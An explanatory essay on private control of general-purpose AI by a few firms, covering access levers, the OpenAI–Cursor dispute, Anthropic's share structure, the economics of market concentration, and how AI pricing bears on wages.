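# Private control of general-purpose AI by a few firms, and the dispute over it

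## What is controlled, by whom, and through which levers

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write, program, analyse and do research across many fields, whereas older systems each did one task. A few companies own the most capable ones and decide who may use them, at what price and for what. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that on 12 November it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought, and that Cursor would get none of its future models. OpenAI let the deadline pass. On 2 December it reached a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added newer ones, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

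In this case, OpenAI could give or withhold the use of a model. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training the system on text, code and images. Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or change it by further training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model loses the label within months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ, and people dispute whether AGI already exists, but the question of control arises either way because customers already depend on existing models.

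Most of those customers never hold any weights and instead send their work through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the provider's machines, and get the result back. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without asking permission. A developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied. But open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones, so they are an alternative only for customers who don't need the most capable model.

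### Why holding the weights matters

A model owner runs every request on its own machines and gives the customer no copy, so it can change the price, refuse requests, or alter or withdraw the model after the customer has come to depend on it. A company that sells a program for installation on the buyer's own computers has much less control after the sale. It can stop issuing updates or charge more for the next version, but the old copy keeps working. Sellers of cloud subscription software keep some of the control that a model owner has. But the buyer of a cloud accounting service can at least write down what a replacement would have to do, whereas a model's behaviour depends on numbers that the customer cannot inspect, and only testing will show whether another model does the same job.

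Customers can also lose access to a model without any dispute between companies, when the provider retires it. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API, after its usual six months' notice. From then on, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to those models return an error. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have adapted with their own examples, stop working on the same day. Google instead routes requests for its Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so the customer's program keeps running but its answers, speed and cost change.

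Withdrawing a model can also raise the price customers pay, though how far the owner can raise it depends on what else they can use. OpenAI charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for GPT-5 mini (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It recommends replacing that model with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 and $5. A firm that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million back would see its bill rise from $450 to $1,500 if the token counts stayed the same. It could instead cut its bill to $150 by moving to GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 and $0.50, if that model is good enough for its work.

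### One request, from account to invoice

Suppose a security consultant asks a frontier model, through the API, to look for flaws in a client's code. The request carries a key that identifies the account, and the owner's servers check whether the account is active and which models it may call. This lever, admission, lets the owner decide who can use each model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it openly. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Mythos goes to organisations that have passed verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, so a consultant without that approval has to use something else.

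The owner's lever here is its terms of use, which the consultant accepted when opening the account and which govern each request. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that such terms can define permitted research, acceptable content, how data is retained and when an account is suspended. Owners can also use them against competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build rival AI systems with its models, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. The same commentary recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after discovering that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking.

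Automated classifiers then screen the request. These are typically smaller models that the owner has trained to estimate whether a request asks for something forbidden, such as working attack code. The owner's lever is the threshold for blocking a request. A stricter threshold stops more attackers but also more honest consultants, since both may ask the same question about the same flaw. Customers generally cannot see where the threshold is or when the owner moves it.

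If the request passes, the model generates a reply. Its training has already largely determined whether it refuses, how much detail it gives, and what it leaves out. The owner can change these tendencies by training the model further or by attaching standing instructions, hidden from the customer, to every request. This lever is probably the hardest to notice, because it also affects customers who break no rule and trigger no filter.

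The model's owner may log each request and reply on its servers. Contracts and privacy law limit how long it can keep these records and what it can do with them, but within those limits it can see its customers' work in a way that sellers of installed software could not. The logs help the owner detect misuse. The owner may also learn from them which uses of the model earn money, which is valuable if it sells finished products alongside its API.

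The last step in a request is billing. The owner sets the price per token, any discounts and surcharges, and the cap on how many requests an account may send. For instance, OpenAI charges double the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for requests above 272,000 input tokens on the GPT-6 models that replace GPT-5.

Owners sometimes share these levers. Amazon and Google offer Claude through their own clouds and set their own schedules for retiring it. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that when OpenAI announced the Cursor cut-off, developers could still plan to use their own OpenAI keys in Cursor or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

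### Who stands at the frontier

At the end of 2026 the leading developers include OpenAI, whose most advanced model is GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Google, with the Gemini series; and SpaceX, which acquired the Grok models when it absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February. Their order changes quickly. In August the newsletter The Signal reported that Grok 4.6 had scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so that ranking is out of date, but it still indicates how small the gaps between these companies can be.

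Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because the company had to disclose them to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the nine months to 30 September was $33.2 billion, so the third quarter alone brought in more than the first two combined. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the half-year revenue alongside a net loss of $80.7 billion, but that loss is a poor measure of the company's strength. Of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost over nine months, about $94.3 billion was a non-cash accounting charge that rose with the company's own value. Its operating margin in the latest quarter was minus 3 per cent.

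SpaceX's position rests partly on its purchase of Cursor, which it has since renamed Grok Build. According to AI Central, SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor when its annualised revenue was roughly $4 billion. The purchase gave SpaceX direct access to professional programmers. A developer's share of usage inside such a product can differ considerably from its ranking on tests. In August, Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's models at about 5 per cent of his users' traffic, although OpenAI was among the strongest developers.

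### Concentration of the market, of capability and of decisions

Complaints about concentration in AI conflate three things: a market with few sellers, a capability that few actors have, and a company in which few people make the decisions. Each can exist without the others, and each needs separate evidence.

Prices suggest real competition. In August, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.6 cost $2 and $6. By 1 December, GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model in the same line, cost $2 and $10. Cheaper computing may explain part of the fall, but a seller without rivals would have had less reason to pass the saving on.

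The sellers are nevertheless less independent than their number suggests. Marciniak argues that several models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, so infrastructure can be concentrated even when products vary. For example, SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity. Google, which competes with Anthropic in selling models, was also among the business partners due to take part in a $26 billion private placement of Anthropic's shares.

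Concentration of capability is how far the best models surpass what everyone else can obtain. Counting sellers or their revenue would not measure it, because a market can have many sellers and falling prices while one company keeps its strongest model for approved customers or its own staff. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, meaning harms that emerge as AI spreads through society without any single actor intending them.

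Corporate law governs decision-making inside the firm, and Anthropic is again the clearest case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority binds the rest, four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

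Founder control is not new in the technology industry, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) indicates, but Anthropic's reason for it is less usual. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and has shielded them from investors so that they can put that mission ahead of profit. The argument has some force, since investor pressure could plausibly lead to hasty releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law obliges to weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. But customers and the wider public elect neither the founders nor the trustees, so the arrangement weakens investors' check on the company without adding another from outside.

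### Two questions in dispute

How much power this control gives the owners is a separate question from what right they have to use it, since a company may have a good claim to great power or no claim to even a little.

Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a firm's contracts and technical choices set socially significant conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He considers the danger greatest when a service matters for economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists; he does not count size alone against a company.

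OpenAI's power over Cursor was modest by this test. Truell protested that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but he also expected the practical effect to be small. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown responded by promising more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Cursor's new owner also had things to bargain with. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats an unconfirmed conjecture that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, while OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing. An independent developer with no data centres to offer would have had less bargaining power.

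In August, OpenAI gave three reasons for claiming the right to cancel. It accused Twitter of breaking its contract after Musk bought the company, cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and relied on a clause that let it cancel after a change of control. Between ordinary suppliers, these grounds would probably suffice. They carry less weight when the supplier is hard to replace, because its judgement of one man's trustworthiness then determines what many programmers can use. Critics therefore begin to treat the matter as one of sovereignty rather than contract. OpenAI changed its mind in December, and its only explanation has been a mention of stronger protections, which it did not describe.

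Because several companies compete, critics who object to "a few gatekeepers" need a different argument from critics who object to a monopolist. Critics who allege a monopoly have to show that one seller can raise its prices or turn customers away without losing business to rivals, and the price of Sol and Anthropic's offer to Cursor are evidence against that. Gatekeeping means deciding who may use a capability that lacks good substitutes, for what and on what terms, and several companies can do that at once. To establish it, critics would have to show that the owners refuse the same people or the same uses, or that the difficulty or expense of switching keeps customers with the model they chose first. Price competition does little about shared refusals, because if every owner of a frontier model turns the security consultant away, she has none to use, however many owners there are.

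## Why the strongest models come from so few firms

Training a frontier model costs a great deal up front, while answering one more request costs little. Economists expect an industry with such costs to have few sellers, because the company with the most customers can spread its upfront spending over the most sales. If training a model costs a fixed amount F and each further unit of work it does costs c, a company that sells q units has an average cost of F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows.

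Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $10 billion (F), supplying each unit costs another $1 (c), and customers want 20 billion units in total. If one company supplies them all, the training cost adds $0.50 to each unit, and the average cost is $1.50. If five companies share the market equally, each sells 4 billion units, the training cost adds $2.50 to each unit, and the average cost is $3.50. Customers get the same 20 billion units either way, but the industry spends $70 billion rather than $30 billion because it trains five models instead of one.

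| Equal suppliers | Units each one sells | Average cost if F is $10 billion | Average cost if F is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 10 billion | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 | 4 billion | $3.50 | $6.00 |

Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. Competition in such a market tends to be unstable. Five suppliers with interchangeable models would undercut one another until the price approached $1, and each would lose most of the $10 billion it had spent on training. To survive, a supplier needs a mark-up (its price minus c, the cost of supplying one more unit) large enough to repay its training cost, F. At a price p and total sales Q, the market can sustain at most (p − c)Q/F suppliers, which is two at a price of $2 and five at $3.50. The formula therefore predicts heavy losses, then exits or mergers,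 then higher prices. It also implies that a large mark-up is weak evidence of monopoly profit, since five suppliers charging $3.50 would only break even.

The arithmetic treats every unit as the same product, but a bank may prefer one company's model for reading contracts and another's for writing code. Sellers whose models differ can each keep a mark-up without losing all their customers, so more of them survive. The arithmetic also leaves out how F depends on what the company is trying to build. Last year's best model costs less to match than it did to build, because chips improve and competitors learn the methods, even while the cost of building a new best model rises.

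Some entrants don't need to recover the cost of developing models by selling them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. They also cite xAI, which had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

### How the market could tip

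Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a researcher at Cornell University, divide the fixed cost into pre-training, which creates the general model, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular use at much lower cost. Since one pre-trained model can check code, plan holidays and edit text, its owner can spread the cost of pre-training over customers in many industries.

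The cost of computing for training frontier models has grown fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that rate held, a frontier training run would cost about $4 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. They write of trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, which would require somewhat faster growth than these figures imply. They also note that no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

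Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. Later figures don't settle the question. The whole generative AI market was estimated at $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic alone had about eleven times that much revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A training cost that tripled every year would have risen almost thirtyfold from 2023 to 2026. Including the revenue of OpenAI, Google and other companies would close at least some of that gap, and perhaps all of it.

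Korinek and Vipra worry that the AI market will tip toward one or a few firms, as many digital platform markets did after the early 2000s. In those markets, a rush of entrants followed the first mover, and the firms competed fiercely and lost money for years. The losses forced most of them out, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. If AI follows the same course, fierce competition today is little evidence that the market will be competitive in ten years, because companies may be accepting losses in the hope of being among the survivors.

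The comparison with platforms only partly holds. A social network becomes more useful as one's friends join it, but ChatGPT users gain little from one another. Their conversations can help train later models, though Korinek and Vipra don't consider them the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging companies can benefit if each further batch of data helps much less than the last. Habit matters more, since people used to one assistant are hard to win over.

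AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lacked. A company can use its best model to write the code for the next one, even before it sells that best model to anybody. Google said in 2024 that AI already produced more than a quarter of its new code. If AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of progress slows it down, the leader's advantage grows with each generation, and in the extreme case rivals never catch up. Otherwise, the loop gives the leader only a temporary advantage.

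In a draft of September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described one model, GPT-4, as having a clear technological lead. They had to revise that account because, by November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Users would have preferred the top model's answer to the second's only about 55 per cent of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as the formula predicts for interchangeable products. Revenue had spread much less than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, for another 30 per cent.

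### Chips, clouds, data and acquisitions

A company that can afford a training run may still be unable to get the chips for it. In February 2024, analysts at Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and Korinek and Vipra expected access to computing to remain a bottleneck for years. A data centre also needs a site with enough electricity, and a large grid connection can take years to build. Companies that ordered chips and secured power early therefore have an advantage over a newcomer with the same budget. But scarcity also reduces the savings from being large. The formula F/q + c holds c constant, but when chips are short, serving one more customer means turning away another or delaying a training run, so a large company saves less than the formula suggests.

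Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in May 2023 that a handful of businesses controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that other AI companies rely on (Fortune, 2023). Cloud computing remains concentrated. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's capacity, and all three are also racing to lead in AI.

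The cloud companies have also invested in the developers they supply. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. These investments add a competitor to the market by paying for training that a developer could not otherwise afford, but they also make that competitor dependent on a company that may sell rival models. Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft could use its exclusive position to strangle OpenAI once Microsoft had its own models. By August 2026, however, customers could also reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft had less power to do this.

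CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that hardware, models and applications each have different companies and competitive conditions. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is sound and can support either side of the dispute. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among model developers but a near-monopoly in the chips they use. Google has designed its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were developing theirs, but a start-up can hardly do the same.

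Companies that already run large consumer services have an advantage in data. Google can train on YouTube, Meta can train on Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceX can train its Grok models on posts from X. Outsiders have fewer sources than they once did. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI from automatically collecting their pages. Companies that lack data can generate artificial training data instead, but they need more chips to do so.

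Some smaller developers have given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that all three start-ups had realised how few developers the market could support. The fixed-cost model predicts such exits, though these three could have had other causes.

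Hugging Face runs the main site from which developers download open-weight models. Nvidia confirmed its purchase of the company in September 2026, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. Two years earlier, Nvidia was one of several investors in Hugging Face, alongside rival chip makers such as AMD and Intel. Nvidia has a reason to keep the site open, since people who run open-weight models need chips. But it could favour software that works best on its own chips, and the other former investors can no longer object as shareholders.

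### How long a lead lasts

These barriers do not seem to have closed the market yet, because the lead now passes quickly from one model to another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single capability score and records which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each and always for less than 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out or that competition has since become much fiercer, which may both be true. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, has since described new releases every two to six weeks.

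Epoch AI counts models, however, so its count includes cases where a company's new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 had the two longest leads after GPT-4, and because o1 replaced o1-mini, OpenAI held the top position for at least 194 days in a row. From June 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro held it one after another. According to Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, the record has passed from one developer to another 12 times since GPT-4's release. Some of the changes are also too small to matter. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty range for each model spanned more than ten points.

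Even on the lower count, the leaders have not stayed ahead of their rivals for long. But frequent changes of lead among the same few companies do not show that a new one could join them. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chinese developers include some of the world's largest technology companies, so the barriers are probably high for anyone smaller.

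Open-weight models are the most direct threat to an owner's mark-up, because other companies can run them and compete on price. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the strongest open-weight model and found the last date on which it would have matched the best model available, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the earlier model. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

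The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders can't test them and the comparison leaves them out. Still, a lag of four to six months gives an owner little time to recover a large F before a free alternative of similar quality appears. The owner can stay ahead only by training the next model, which costs more.

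### Old capability gets cheaper, the newest less so

The economist Jason Furman cites prices as evidence that competition works. In a New York Times essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), he cites an analysis that put the price of performance equal to GPT-4's at $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and $0.40 at the time he wrote, a fall of 98 per cent, or about 70 per cent a year. The starting date is imprecise, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but moving it by a few months barely changes the annual rate. Furman adds that OpenAI's monthly subscription has stayed at $20 for three years while the product has improved substantially, and that free versions now offer things few people would have imagined until recently.

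For customers who want the newest model, however, the price per token has risen and fallen since 2024 without a lasting decline. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of its leading models by 92 per cent for a given amount of output between March 2023 and November 2024. GPT-4o then cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much in August 2026, but by December GPT-6.2 Sol, which is not OpenAI's most advanced model, cost $10. Token prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because models that reason at length before answering use more tokens, and a better model may finish work that a cheaper one would get wrong.

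The two trends are compatible. Once several companies and an open-weight developer can all supply a capability, its price falls towards c. The newest capability has fewer suppliers for a few months, so its owner can charge what customers will pay. Falling prices for old capability are good evidence that mark-ups do not last on any one model, but weak evidence about the mark-up on the best model at a given moment. A higher price may also reflect higher running costs, and outsiders can't see c. Anthropic's slightly negative operating margin suggests that any mark-up it earns is spent on training and other costs.

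### Two leaders, or a fierce contest

Furman concludes that the leading edge of AI has become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating, in the essay opening reprinted in RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal* (2026). He argues that users can switch easily, which forces companies to pass on their gains. Staff also move between companies and carry knowledge with them, and he contrasts this with the years when Silicon Valley companies agreed not to poach one another's employees. According to Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, Furman also credits open models, and concedes that profits remain uncertain and that regulation may still be needed to manage risks.

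Researchers who change jobs spread knowledge mainly among companies that can afford to hire them. Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to lure them away. Switching models is easy for a person with a $20 subscription, but a company that has built software around one model has to test and adapt that software again. According to Brookings, when OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

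Brookings also cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, but better quality or a habit of using open models for simple jobs would produce the same figures, so the figures don't refute Furman.

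Noah Smith, an economics blogger, used to share Furman's expectation. In December 2025 he wondered whether AI would become a vital business with thin margins, like air travel and solar power. By April 2026, when he wrote *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* on his blog Noahpinion, he thought this less likely. AI agents that write software had brought Anthropic and OpenAI rapidly growing revenue, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. Anthropic had also just delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because the model was too good at hacking.

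Smith argues that security is a contest. For most work, a model nearly as good as the best will do, and customers can take the cheaper one. But a bank under attack from someone with the strongest model needs a model at least as strong, and it will pay in proportion to what it could lose. Even if the leading companies keep their best models away from attackers, defenders still have to pay to find their own flaws first. Smith expects the same pattern in trading, litigation, fraud prevention and competitive advertising. Customers in these fields would accept a large mark-up on the best model and have little use for the second best, so only the leaders could repay a rising F.

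The first step has some support, since AI seems to be finding software flaws on a large scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The count doesn't show what anyone paid, or whether a weaker model would have found most of the same flaws.

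The further conclusion that the same two companies will lead permanently is harder to defend. Smith concedes that Google and the Chinese developers could catch up if progress slows, and that some people doubt Mythos is as good at hacking as Anthropic claims. xAI, which he had counted out, was back among the leaders within four months with Grok 4.6. An arms race enriches whichever company has the best model at the time, so it entrenches two companies only if the same two stay ahead. If attackers can get nothing better than open-weight models, a defender could buy from the third- or fourth-ranked company and still be several months ahead of the attackers.

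Furman's case would be stronger if a company outside the present group took the lead, if large business customers moved their work within weeks when a rival offered a better price, or if the lag for open-weight models stayed at four months or shrank. Smith's prediction would look better if banks and software companies paid the same two suppliers a lasting premium while cheaper models of similar strength were on sale, or if Google or SpaceX stopped training frontier models. The increase in the open-weight lag from three months to four slightly favours Smith's prediction, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

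Profits will be hard to interpret while training costs keep rising, because a company can earn a large mark-up on each request and spend all of it on the next model. If training costs levelled off, it would be easier to tell whether Furman or Smith is right. Furman's view implies that competition would then push the price of even the best models down towards the cost of running them, whereas Smith's implies that security customers would go on paying the premium and the two leaders would keep it as profit.

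## How the price of AI labour bears on wages and profits

The price of AI labour, meaning mental work that AI systems do in place of people or alongside them, also matters to people who never buy it. An employer has little reason to pay a person more than it would cost to have a model do the same work.

Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, and a model can do it with *a* units (such as tokens) at a price *p* per unit. At an hourly wage *w*, the employer pays *wh* for the person's work and *ap* for the model's. If the employer considers the two equally good, it will hire the person only when *wh* is no more than *ap*, so the highest wage it will pay is *w* = *ap*/*h*. The actual wage may be lower, because other people who can do the task compete for the job.

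Suppose a market report takes either ten hours of a person's time or 20 million tokens, which cost the model's owner $1 per million to supply.

| Price per million tokens | Cost of the AI report to the employer | Wage ceiling per hour | Owner's gain over supply cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $20 | $2 | $0 |
| $5 | $100 | $10 | $80 |
| $15 | $300 | $30 | $280 |

Employers seldom consider the two versions quite equal. If a manager who earns $60 an hour must spend half an hour checking the AI report, the employer's cost rises by $30 and the wage ceiling by $3 an hour, whatever the price of tokens. When tokens cost $1 a million, checking adds more to the ceiling than the tokens do.

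### What a mark-up does to the ceiling

Cheap AI lowers the wage ceiling, while powerful AI companies raise it when they charge more, though popular accounts tend to treat the two as a single threat to workers. An owner that raises its price from $1 to $15 lifts the ceiling from $2 to $30 and gains $280 on each report it still sells. Competition between owners pushes the price back towards $1. The ceiling then falls to $2, and the employer keeps the $280 or, if it has competitors, passes it on to its clients.

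A higher ceiling can help the report's human author only if it exceeds what she could earn elsewhere. If she can earn $18 an hour in another job, she will leave when tokens cost $1 or $5, and the model will write the reports. At $15, the employer can offer her between $18 and $30 an hour and still save money. The mark-up works like a tax on AI labour that the model's owner collects. It preserves some jobs, but it also makes whatever people produce with AI more expensive and keeps people in work that a model could do for much less. The author's ten hours on a report are worth $180 in another job, while the model would use $20 of computing, so the economy loses $160 on every report she writes.

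The AI's owner makes no sale if the employer hires the worker instead. If the owner knew that she would not work for less than $18 an hour, it would charge just under $9 per million tokens, win the job and gain almost $160 per report. A mark-up protects her only if it makes the owner's price too high to win her particular job, which may well happen when the owner charges thousands of customers the same price.

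### Charging each customer what it can bear

An owner might have two customers that each need one such report a week. A law firm pays its report writers $60 an hour and would pay up to $600 for an AI report. A local newspaper pays $20 an hour and would pay up to $200. If the owner must charge both the same price, it can sell two reports at $200 each and make $360 after supply costs, or sell one at $600 and make $580. It therefore charges $600, and the newspaper keeps its human writer.

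If the owner can set separate prices, it charges the law firm just under $600 and the newspaper just under $200, for a total gain of almost $760. The newspaper's writer, whom a single price happened to protect, now loses her work unless she accepts less than $20 an hour. The newspaper saves almost nothing, because the owner takes nearly the whole saving from automation. Separate pricing does, however, end the waste of having a person spend ten hours on work that needs $20 of computing.

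To price this way, an owner must know what the work is worth to each customer, which it may learn from contract negotiations and, where its contracts allow, from its logs. It must also stop the newspaper from reselling cheap access to the law firm, and its terms of use can forbid such resale. Rivals are harder to deal with, because a second owner with an equally good model can offer the law firm the same report for $500, and the two will bid the price down towards $20. Customer-by-customer pricing would therefore be easiest with a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which is available only to approved organisations and may have few substitutes.

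### Keeping the model in-house

The owner of a model can also stop selling a capability and use it to sell finished work, competing with its former customers. Suppose that consultancies sell market reports for $700 each, spending $600 on wages and $100 on finding clients and running an office. The model's owner could produce a report with $20 of computing, but its other expenses would be $150 because it knows the business less well. It would therefore make $530 by selling the report itself. A consultancy would pay up to $600 for tokens that replaced its wages, so the owner could make up to $580 by selling those instead. An owner that can charge its customers the full value of its model has no reason to enter a business that they run better.

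If the owner has to charge everyone the same price, however, it might earn more by becoming a consultancy itself. When most of its customers resemble the newspaper, it might charge $200 for a report's worth of tokens and gain only $180 from each report that a consultancy sells. But to compete as a consultancy, it would have to stop supplying the others or sell them only a weaker model, since a consultancy that paid $200 for tokens could offer reports for $300. By using its model in-house, an owner can thus earn from its most valuable customers' markets what it could not charge those customers directly. An owner that trades in financial markets has a different reason to keep a model to itself, because a forecast loses value as more traders act on it.

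An owner that withholds its model from other firms can still push down wages in the markets it enters. If the owner cuts the price of a report to $400, a rival consultancy that needs ten hours of writing and $100 of other costs per report can pay its writers at most $30 an hour, down from $60, even though it cannot buy the model.

SpaceX could already do something similar in programming, since it owns the Grok models and bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with those other companies might build on Grok. OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor showed that a supplier can stop selling access to its models at a few months' notice, although OpenAI gave other reasons for the threat.

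### Restrepo's economy without scarce human skill

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale University economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AGI eventually makes it possible to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. He includes physical work because he assumes computers can control machines. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and computing each earn what they add to output.

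Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or if its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. It is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. His main result is that computing eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, even though one might expect people to specialise in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in trade. The number of people is limited while computing keeps growing, so any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back the rest of the economy.

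Once that has happened, a worker's wage equals the price of computing multiplied by the amount needed to replicate her most computing-intensive task. This is the same wage ceiling, where a/h is the computing that replaces an hour of work and p is a price without any mark-up. The wage stays above zero because the computing that does her job could be used for something else. Scarce chips can therefore keep the ceiling high even without a gatekeeper. If another customer would pay $100 for the computing that a market report uses, a competitive supplier will charge $100 too, and the ceiling will be $10 an hour instead of $2. The extra income goes to the owners of the chips and data centres.

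Labour's share of income still falls. If Q is the economy's stock of computing and H is the computing needed to replicate all human work, the share cannot exceed H/(Q + H). That limit is a half when Q equals H and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H.

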